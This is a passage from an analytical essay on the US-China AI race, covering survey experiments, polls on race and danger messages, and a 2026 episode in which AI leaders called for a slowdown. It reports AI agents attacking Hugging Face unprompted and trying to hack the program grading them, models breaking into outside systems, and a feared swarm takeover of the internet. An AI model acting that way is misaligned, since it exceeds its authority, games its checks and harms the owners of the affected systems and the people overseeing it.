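- **Physical uses.** Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped to set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data.

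Spending plans support the same conclusion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Even if China's government hid its intentions, it would have trouble hiding an AGI programme on the American scale, and China does not yet have the chips for one.

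This evidence does not show whether Chinese leaders have rejected a sprint for AGI or merely lack the means for one. Laboratories that cannot buy enough chips have to care about efficiency, and DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about trying to achieve AGI. If Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers can eventually supply enough chips, leaders who now favour wide use of AI may find AGI more attractive.

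### Whether Washington could create its own competitor

If Chan is right about Chinese policymakers, their government had not entered a race to AGI when the commissioner Jacob Helberg claimed in 2024 that China was "racing towards AGI". But a false belief that it had could still start a race through the security dilemma. If Americans spend more and impose more restrictions because they think Beijing is racing, Chinese officials may conclude that AGI must be decisive and start racing too.

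Zeng fears a "self-fulfilling prophecy" of this kind in military AI. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* says the American story of competition makes cooperation unthinkable to many people in industry and government, but it also says Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they have learned. The organisation campaigns for arms control, and its account of Chinese openness is more hopeful than most.

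So far the prophecy has come true only in part. By the time Chan testified, Chinese officials had had almost two years to read Aschenbrenner's essay and seventeen months to read the Commission's call for a Manhattan Project, yet Chan still did not think AGI was their goal. American talk about AGI seems to have influenced Beijing much less than American chip controls did.

### The case that silence would change nothing

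Others see China as a determined competitor regardless of what Americans say. In October 2018 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI and said that China must be in the "front ranks" of AI theory and master the core technologies itself. Earlier that year the defence ministry had created two research centres for AI and unmanned systems, with a combined research staff of more than 200. Harvard's Belfer Center wrote that in some respects China was "simply more determined to win". All this happened years before ChatGPT, so recent warnings about AGI did not cause it.

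Chinese leaders have also criticized arms races while taking part in them. In 2018 Fu Ying, a senior legislator, called for countries to cooperate against the threat AI posed to mankind. At the United Nations that year, China supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that Allen thought the ban would be useless. He did not conclude that the officials' worries were fake, since governments have often regretted arms races and taken part in them anyway.

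China's ability in AI is also real. Chan points to Chinese research that American scientists recognise as original, and testified that Chinese laboratories had stayed close behind the leading American ones despite the chip controls.

This view is persuasive about AI in general. Beijing wanted to lead in AI before anyone in Washington was talking about an AGI race, and it learned most from things like AlphaGo and ChatGPT, which Americans could not have kept quiet. The view is less persuasive about AGI, because a government can want to lead in robots, surveillance and military AI without being committed to building superintelligence before anyone else. And people who fear AGI need not stay silent, since they can warn that it is dangerous without presenting it as a race against a rival.

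### Copied models

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic had already accused several Chinese laboratories of distillation, and OpenAI and Google had documented similar campaigns, run through networks of accounts that hid the operators' identities.

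Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The Americans saw the campaigns as theft by a rival that would do anything to catch up, while the Chinese could easily see the complaint as another attempt to hold their companies back.

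The two governments' suspicions also make it harder to see what the dispute over distillation means for a slowdown. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. If so, Chinese progress depends on American progress, and an American slowdown would slow both countries. Chan and two people familiar with Chinese developers thought distillation was only part of the explanation. If they are right, China could keep advancing during an American pause, which would make the pause riskier for Washington. Officials who say both that China merely copies and that it would race ahead if America stopped need to explain how both can be true.

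### Beijing and the slowdown debate

When American AI executives called for a slowdown that September, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded with *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). The article accepted much of the warning about AI's dangers, describing recent cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems. It argued that winning a race would not remove shared risks. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told the newspaper that Washington was neglecting safety because it was preoccupied with containing China.

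The newspaper objected to the rival message, noting that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. Xin said that governance should not be used to "lock in existing technological advantages". Stalin had a similar fear about international control of the atomic bomb in 1946. A Chinese official could believe everything Amodei wrote about the danger and still have no reason to accept a slowdown that kept China behind.

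State media are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders think in private, and Beijing's appeals to the good of all humanity also serve its interests. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (Vuori, 2024) describes states' use of such language as a bid for major-power status. China was also not offering to slow down. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) thought that Beijing took many of AI's risks more seriously than Washington did, but that it saw runaway AI as a problem for Americans to fix.

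Xi visited Washington in late September, for the first time in more than a decade. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that he and Trump had both already rebuffed the calls for a slowdown. They still agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments confirmed the agreement. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet by November. The name uses Trump's preferred term for all AI and does not mean that the two governments had agreed to discuss systems far beyond human ability.

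The agreement did not commit either country to develop AI more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. An American laboratory that lost control of a model might have to alert Beijing through the US government, which wanted to keep the model's abilities secret from Beijing.

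## What survey experiments and polls show about race messages

Officials in Washington and Beijing heard about an AI race from many people at once, so it is hard to tell how any one warning affected them. A framing experiment avoids that problem because randomly assigned groups should differ only in what they read. But respondents are usually ordinary citizens, who cannot start or stop an AI programme.

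### The arms race experiment of 2018

The experiment that comes closest to testing the rival message is in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a study of American opinion from the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults between 6 and 14 June 2018, matched to the population by age, gender, race and education. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and the foundation Good Ventures funded the work. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which made it harder to search for a striking result afterwards.

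All participants first read that leading analysts said an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The others also read one of three messages, which Zhang and Dafoe print in full in *Appendix B*.

The nationalist message reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official described "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project" and thought China might get there first. The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush out military AI that they did not understand or could not control, and that accidents could escalate to the use of nuclear weapons. It ended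 with Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity message repeated the war-risk warning word for word but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but also that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

People then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

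| Message after the opening text | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The rest were neutral or did not know. The nationalist message did not raise support for military AI, and the group that read it was, if anything, slightly less supportive of both policies. The only statistically significant effect Zhang and Dafoe found was that the war-risk message lowered support for military investment.

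### What the 27 per cent measures

In their chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe put that effect at 27 per cent. The share who agreed fell by only three points, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of the supporters changed their minds.

The figure appears to describe a change in the average score, with strong agreement counted as 2, neutrality as 0 and strong disagreement as −2. According to *Appendix A*, "don't know" answers received the average score of the whole sample. Scored this way, the control group averages about 0.61 and the war-risk group about 0.45, which is roughly 27 per cent lower.

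A percentage of this kind is not very informative, because zero is only the middle of the scale. If the control group had averaged 0.2, the same shift would have been a fall of more than 80 per cent. The scale runs from −2 to 2, and the message moved the average by about 4 per cent of that range. Zhang and Dafoe write in their summary that the message "slightly decreases" support, which is a fairer description.

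Even this small effect may be partly luck. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still pass the usual significance test about one time in four.

The common-humanity message is another reason for caution. It contained the same warning about uncontrollable weapons and accidental escalation, yet it did not change support for military AI. If the difference is real, the closing quotations must have caused it. Musk blamed the competition itself for a future war, while Hawking spoke of the technology's dangers and then offered some hope. Perhaps people turn against an arms race more when told that racing will get them killed than when told that the weapons are dangerous, but one experiment of this size cannot settle that.

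### What the control group had already read

The experiment's most serious limit is that all four groups, including the control group, first read that an arms race with China was beginning. If that opening text raised support for military AI by ten points in every group, the table would not show it. The experiment therefore cannot measure the effect of first hearing about a race, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to mention one.

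It does show that a more vivid rival message added little to a plain one. With about 500 people per group, the margin of error on each difference in average score is about 0.13 points or slightly more, so the nationalist message is unlikely to have raised support by more than about 0.1 points.

The respondents were also already familiar with the idea of a strong Chinese competitor. In another part of the survey, 53 per cent of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46 per cent of those asked about the United States said the same of their own country. The experiment took place more than four years before ChatGPT and concerned military AI in general. None of its messages described an AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work.

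### Support for arming and for talking

About half the sample supported investment in military AI and about half supported cooperation with China. The two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean that stronger support for one policy always went with stronger opposition to the other. Zhang and Dafoe also report that 29 per cent of those who favoured cooperation favoured more military investment. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation, because the share would be closer to half if the answers were unrelated. Either figure implies that many people supported both policies.

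The war-risk message made people slightly more likely to treat the policies as alternatives, but the correlation in that group was still very weak, at −0.12 (*Appendix C*). Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people who warn about an arms race need to say outright that military investment makes cooperation less likely. They suggested testing longer material, such as opinion articles and videos.

Wanting both can be consistent, since governments often do both at once. But it means that if a speaker describes a race without saying that everyone should slow down, listeners may draw a different conclusion.

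### Messages about danger without a rival

Later experiments have mostly tested messages about AI's benefits and risks that don't mention a foreign competitor. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) tested single-sentence messages. Support for developing AI was 58 per cent among people who read nothing about its effects, 59 per cent among those who read that it could improve lives, and 55 per cent among those who read that it could spell the end of humanity.

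Longer texts seem to have a larger effect. In May 2024 researchers divided a nationally representative sample of 3,165 Americans into three groups. One read only a short definition of AI. The other two also read a mock news article of just over 400 words about AI's effects on jobs, health care, public safety and education, which was hopeful about all four for one group and alarming about all four for the other. The articles influenced both what people expected from AI and how much they supported developing it. But the alarming article warned of harms such as job losses and pupils never learning to write, which is very different from warning about extinction.

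Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, varied the emotional tone of messages about existential risk from AI. The fearful message raised people's estimate of the danger most. Fearful, hopeful and mixed messages all increased support for regulation. The hopeful one increased it most, apparently because it also persuaded people that regulation could work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

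An experiment on AI's environmental effects, the only one of these with a question about public money, showed a similar pattern. Bad news raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidising AI-enabled technology, while good news had the opposite effects. Whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

In these experiments, messages about harm push public opinion towards restraint, as the case for warning would predict. None of the experiments supports the idea that people who hear that AI is dangerous start to want more of it. But the experiments don't mention a rival, and the message about a rival overturned the result in the simple calculation about a state deciding whether to race.

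### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between two invented proposals whose features varied at random. For example, one might be a plan for safety run by governments at the international level, and the other a plan for innovation run by companies at the national level. From many such choices, researchers can work out how much each feature adds to a proposal's chances of being chosen.

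The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Separate rounds covered AI at work, in policing and in war, and each began with a balanced account of benefits and risks.

Safety mattered more than any other feature. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 points and roughly four times the gap on either of the other features. The preference for safety was just as clear for warfare as for the workplace, and it was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People who thought AI risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly, while left-wing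 and right-wing respondents did not differ.

The results are less encouraging for an international agreement. People in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers, which an agreement to slow an AGI race would need above all. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell respondents that choosing safety might let another country get ahead. "Innovation" is a mild word for what a government thinks it would lose by coming second, so the 12-point gap may overstate how firmly people would support safety if they were warned about a rival.

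### Leadership rated on its own

Poll results depend heavily on how the question brings up China. When pollsters ask only whether American leadership in AI is important, most people say it is.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans. Respondents rated the importance of their country being the world leader in AI from 0, "unimportant", to 10, "critical to U.S. national interest". Thirty-seven per cent chose 10, and 72 per cent chose 6 or more. The figures were almost identical when they rated how concerned they would be if China became the leader. RAND, a research institute, initiated the survey and funded it from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

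RAND's survey asked people to rate the importance of American leadership in AI out of 10, but not to rank it against other goals. It therefore cannot support RAND's conclusion that the public seems to regard winning the AI race as a top national priority. A more revealing result is that people who knew AI applications better thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND took this to mean that many of them want the technology's benefits more than they fear a competitor.

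In late June 2026 the non-partisan Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence" (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Forty-three per cent said extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important. Fifty-four per cent of Republicans and people who lean Republican chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

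Pew also asked which country was ahead. China was the answer of 36 per cent and the United States of 12 per cent, while 18 per cent thought the two about equal and 33 per cent were not sure. The best American models were ahead of the best Chinese ones. So a large part of the public already saw China as a stronger rival than most American officials described, yet fewer than half of the public thought it very important to lead.

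Leadership again does worse when a poll lists it with other goals. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, asking how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said this about protecting workers. About half said it about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

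In the same poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) chose "too fast". Respondents from the two parties agreed on the importance of human control but differed on competing with other countries.

Some of this polling comes from interested parties. In March 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work is threatened by AI, published a survey on AI policy. It found that guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The result fits AP-NORC's, but a sponsor that wants guardrails has little reason to publish a poll that found the opposite.

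### Safety with a price attached

Other pollsters have asked people to accept a trade-off. The mildest version of the question mentions delay but no rival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey by an American university, asked about safety standards that might slow development. It was published on 30 September, two weeks after AI executives called for a slowdown. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 per cent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

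In a poll of registered voters, Fox News mentioned China as a reason to develop AI quickly (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and the American lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Swartz names no outside sponsor for the poll. In September, Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

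| Poll | What restraint might cost, in the question | Result | Party divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% for independent safety standards, 9% against | Not given |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | None stated, but the fast option is "to stay ahead of countries like China" | 8 in 10 for a careful approach, 2 in 10 for speed | Majorities for caution across the board |
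| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Potentially giving up the lead in AI to China | A majority for stricter rules | Republicans less keen, but more of them for rules than against |
| Politico, September 2026 (Goddard) | Slowing down and potentially falling behind | Split | Trump voters especially keen to keep the lead |

Support for restraint shrinks as poll questions state its drawbacks more explicitly. Fox asked about a careful approach that would "manage potential risks to the U.S.", which sounds patriotic. It did not say that caution would mean losing the race. Change Research did include this in its question and still found majority support for restraint. Politico's respondents were divided, even though 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

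The table is only suggestive, because the polls differ in more than whether they mention China. Fox and Change Research asked registered voters, while Quinnipiac asked adults. Politico asked about slowing down, which many people may like less than rules, in the month when Trump and the AI executives were publicly disagreeing about a slowdown. A pollster could isolate the effect of the wording by giving each of the four wordings to a random quarter of one sample.

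### How both answers can be true

Most of the 2,299 voters Change Research surveyed in March 2025 wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's AI development, and most also preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive. A voter who rates American leadership at 7 out of 10 and human control of AI at 9 would count towards both RAND's 72 per cent and the majority for stricter rules. Such ratings show that people care about a goal, but people have to choose between goals to show what they would give up for it.

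Some people may also doubt that they have to choose between rules and the lead. Change Research said that rules might "potentially" mean losing the lead. A voter who thinks that safe products sell better, or that China will have accidents too, can support the rules without expecting to lose anything. That voter might change sides if a trusted official said the loss was certain.

This helps explain how officials who want to race and campaigners for safety can both claim public support. The officials can accurately cite numbers from RAND, and the campaigners can do the same with Quinnipiac.

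Democrats and Republicans give human control of AI about the same importance, but they are 20 points apart on American leadership. Talk of AI's dangers may therefore appeal to both parties more evenly than talk of China. Or Republicans may be following Trump, who has made AI dominance a party cause, in which case the gap would narrow under a president who disagreed with him.

### A direct test of the two messages

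Testing whether warnings backfire requires an experiment with four groups. One would read nothing about AI's dangers or a race, one only a danger message, one only a rival message, and one both. Everyone would then say whether they supported specific safety measures, such as compulsory testing or a treaty, and race measures, such as a crash programme. None of the experiments above has this design. Zhang and Dafoe gave every participant a rival message, and the later experiments didn't include one.

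The fourth group is the most important, since most real warnings about an AGI race contain both messages. If this group supported a crash programme more than people who had read nothing did, the mixed warning would have backfired, at least with the public. If they also wanted a treaty, the result would resemble the one from 2018, and researchers would have to make people choose between the programme and the treaty.

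Such an experiment would need about 650 people per group to have a four in five chance of detecting a shift as big as the one after the war-risk message. Testing whether the rival message cancels the danger message would take about twice as many per group, because that comparison involves all four groups and each adds its own error.

### From opinion to security policy

Even a perfect experiment on the public would reveal little about governments unless public opinion influences what they do. Zhang and Dafoe expected public opinion to matter more for AI policy over time, as it has for immigration and trade. That influence is harder to assume for security policy, because much of it is secret and voters rarely follow the details.

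The evidence on whether the public influences security policy is mixed. In *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (2005), the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page compared surveys of officials, business leaders, experts and the public over almost three decades. Officials' views followed those of internationally minded business leaders most closely, then those of experts, and the general public had much less effect. If AI policy works the same way, what the heads of AI companies tell officials matters more than what they tell voters.

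Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2020 with an experiment on members of the Israeli parliament. The politicians considered an imaginary military crisis, and each read randomly assigned information about public opinion. They were more willing to use force when the public supported it, and they expected defying the public to do them serious political damage. But voters can see a military strike and know who ordered it, while a classified AI programme may give them nothing to react to.

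So far American AI policy has not followed the polls. Lundgren and Tallberg judge the American approach, which stresses innovation and self-regulation, to be the furthest from what citizens want, including American citizens. Large majorities also supported a nuclear freeze, but Congress never imposed one. In AP-NORC's survey, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job, and Democrats and Republicans were almost level among the rest. A president loses little by ignoring a majority that doesn't clearly prefer the other party on the issue.

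It is also uncertain whether officials react to messages as the public does. In a 2022 article, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer reviewed experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups' reactions differed less than scholars usually assume. Where their attitudes did differ, the makeup of the two groups explained much of the gap, and expertise explained less.

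That mix could matter for AI. In Pew's survey, 50 per cent of men thought American leadership was extremely or very important, against 36 per cent of women. The figure was 56 per cent among people aged 65 and over and 26 per cent among those under 30, and it was 11 points higher among graduates than among everyone else. Senior security officials tend to be older, male and well educated, so one would expect them to care more about the lead than the average voter, even before seeing any intelligence reports. Lundgren and Tallberg found something similar. Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than other people. They also favoured government control more, and a crash programme would provide that as readily as a safety agency would.

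Probably few of those respondents were responsible for national defence. An official who supports a slowdown and is wrong about China may be blamed for losing a war, a risk that survey respondents don't face when they answer. An experiment that gave the same warnings about AGI to voters and to congressional or defence staff would show whether that responsibility makes people give more weight to the message about a rival.

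## The AI leaders' call for a slowdown in September 2026

No researcher has yet run that experiment. But in September 2026, several of the people who build the most advanced AI warned the public within a single week, and senior American officials responded publicly. Some of the warnings were only about the danger, while the longest was also about China.

### From Pachocki's post to Amodei's essay

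OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its leaders spoke openly of the arrival of AGI. Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the post "An Alien Mind". He believed that no laboratory had solved monitoring or alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, racing forward at all costs seemed "absurd" to him once one took the stakes seriously.

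Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post, which had by then drawn 172 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

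Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday 12 September. Parekh (2026) writes in *'All Together Now' in AI* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier.

These insiders were mostly describing a commercial race. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing each other, and Amodei blamed "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom. A law that bound every American laboratory could stop that race without China's agreement. But the administration was thinking of the race with China.

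The companies were also promoting their technology while they warned about it. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, stronger than Astra, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A defence official who read none of the warnings would still have learned that week how powerful the technology was becoming. If governments did start to race harder, it would be hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product announcements.

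### Three steps and a condition

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development by helping to build the next models. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The agents had also tried to hack into the program that graded them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

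He had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that the models of 2023 were so weak that studying them for safety would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models could teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability might greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check how it trained its models and whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to require it of the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian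 governments, "to the extent this is possible". Training would continue throughout, but companies would take longer to make each model safe.

Amodei also set the condition that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, he argued, those projects would pull ahead and run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that even if these projects avoided disaster, they could then "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

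The essay carried both messages as parts of one argument. Amodei treated the American lead as time that could be used for safety. On that view, the chip controls he asked for are a race measure that makes a safety measure feasible, because anything that holds China back gives American companies longer to be careful. Aschenbrenner had argued much the same in 2024, except that he wanted to build the lead first and use it later, while Amodei wanted to start using it.

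Amodei hoped for a year or two, but Chan had told Congress in April that Chinese laboratories were staying close behind the American ones. If they are only months behind, the second step cannot provide that much time, and the plan depends on the third, which requires China's agreement. The chip controls make that agreement harder to get. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual one.

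In a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that America's main task is to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. This position was not a late addition to win over Washington hawks.

### "We can't pause"

Bessent gave the administration's answer on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned and four days before Amodei's essay. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." The warnings circulating that day were mostly about danger. Coxon's posts and the passages that Axios quotes from Pachocki don't mention any country, so it was Bessent who brought up China as a rival.

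We would expect this if officials hear every warning about AI as news of a contest. But Bessent had talked about China in the same way in June, so Pachocki and Coxon cannot have given him the idea. If anything, Bessent influenced the AI leaders, since Amodei wrote "I agree with Secretary Bessent" in his essay before describing the danger of a Chinese lead. Amodei may have hoped that agreeing with the administration about China would make it more willing to listen about safety.

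On 14 September President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. He also insisted that America had to stay ahead of China, and described the proposed slowdown as a conspiracy that benefited Beijing. At the end of the month Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC that no American should think a coordinated slowdown was "a good strategy".

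Trump called the danger a hoax, so the warning is unlikely to be among his reasons for racing. An official who raced because of the warning would believe that AI could overpower everyone and so want to own it first. Trump did accept the half of Amodei's essay about China, but he already believed that half.

Others thought Amodei had conceded far too much to the hawks. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for an "AI Cold War" and noted that he had told CBS News he held "a hawkish position on China". Shultz complained that Amodei's essay threatened China, whereas the president complained that the same essay helped China.

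### Whether to trust the messengers

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says and that all three steps are potentially good ideas. But he objects that every proposal, when examined in detail, benefits Anthropic. The company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was, in Karpf's words, "not worried enough to delay going public".

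Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but banks let supervisors in because governments require it. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are evaluating. If the industry pays them properly, they depend on the people they are supposed to check. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to check Enron.

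This is a good reason for the government to appoint and pay the evaluators. It is a weaker reason to ignore the warning, since a rule can be needed even if a company profits from it. Amodei had asked governments to make the first step compulsory for his competitors. That partly answers the charge about self-regulation, but Anthropic would still have the advantage of already doing what the rule would require.

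The companies' behaviour gives mixed evidence of their sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that technology companies often say one thing while their lobbyists do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. But Altman said OpenAI would delay its own sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence because companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of.

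Coxon is harder to dismiss as commercially motivated, because he gave up his job. If suspicion of commercial motives were the main reason officials did not believe the warnings, they should have found him more persuasive than Amodei, but there is no sign that they did.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agreed with Amodei that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but he thought the rest of the argument about China skipped too many steps. Different countries may lead in AI models, factory robots, cyber defence and power stations. To show that a Chinese lead would be disastrous, Amodei would have to say which capability China would have, whether the United States could counter it, and how long the advantage would last. A better language model also does not provide the minerals, factories and trained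 soldiers that drones need.

That criticism seems right. "Grave danger" is a large claim, and one sentence about drones does little to support it. Amodei could reply that nobody can describe a superintelligence's weapons in advance, but people could defend almost any fear that way.

Bauschard also saw a contradiction between Amodei's writing on safety, where AI may escape human control, and his writing on China, where AI is an obedient weapon of the state. Amodei has a better answer to this than Bauschard allows, because he wrote that China's projects might lose control of their AI or, if they didn't, might use it to dominate others. His description of American companies as "carefully preventing" the risks is harder to defend, since he wrote the essay largely because an American company's agents had broken into another company's systems. In Tan's model, a state hurries because it believes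 its own AI would be safer than its rival's.

Finally, Bauschard warned that a very large American lead might provoke China. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were about to reach AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. MAIM rests on the same reasoning, which applies to Amodei's plan because the plan would achieve little without a big lead.

### The accord and the new name for AI

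On 29 September Trump gathered the heads of the leading technology companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations" but gives no government body the power to enforce its terms.

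Amodei signed the accord and said it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord contains a weak form of Amodei's first step but nothing like the limits on speed in his second.

Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Before the order, most people who used the term either feared superintelligence or hoped to build it, but the order applied it to everything from chatbots upwards.

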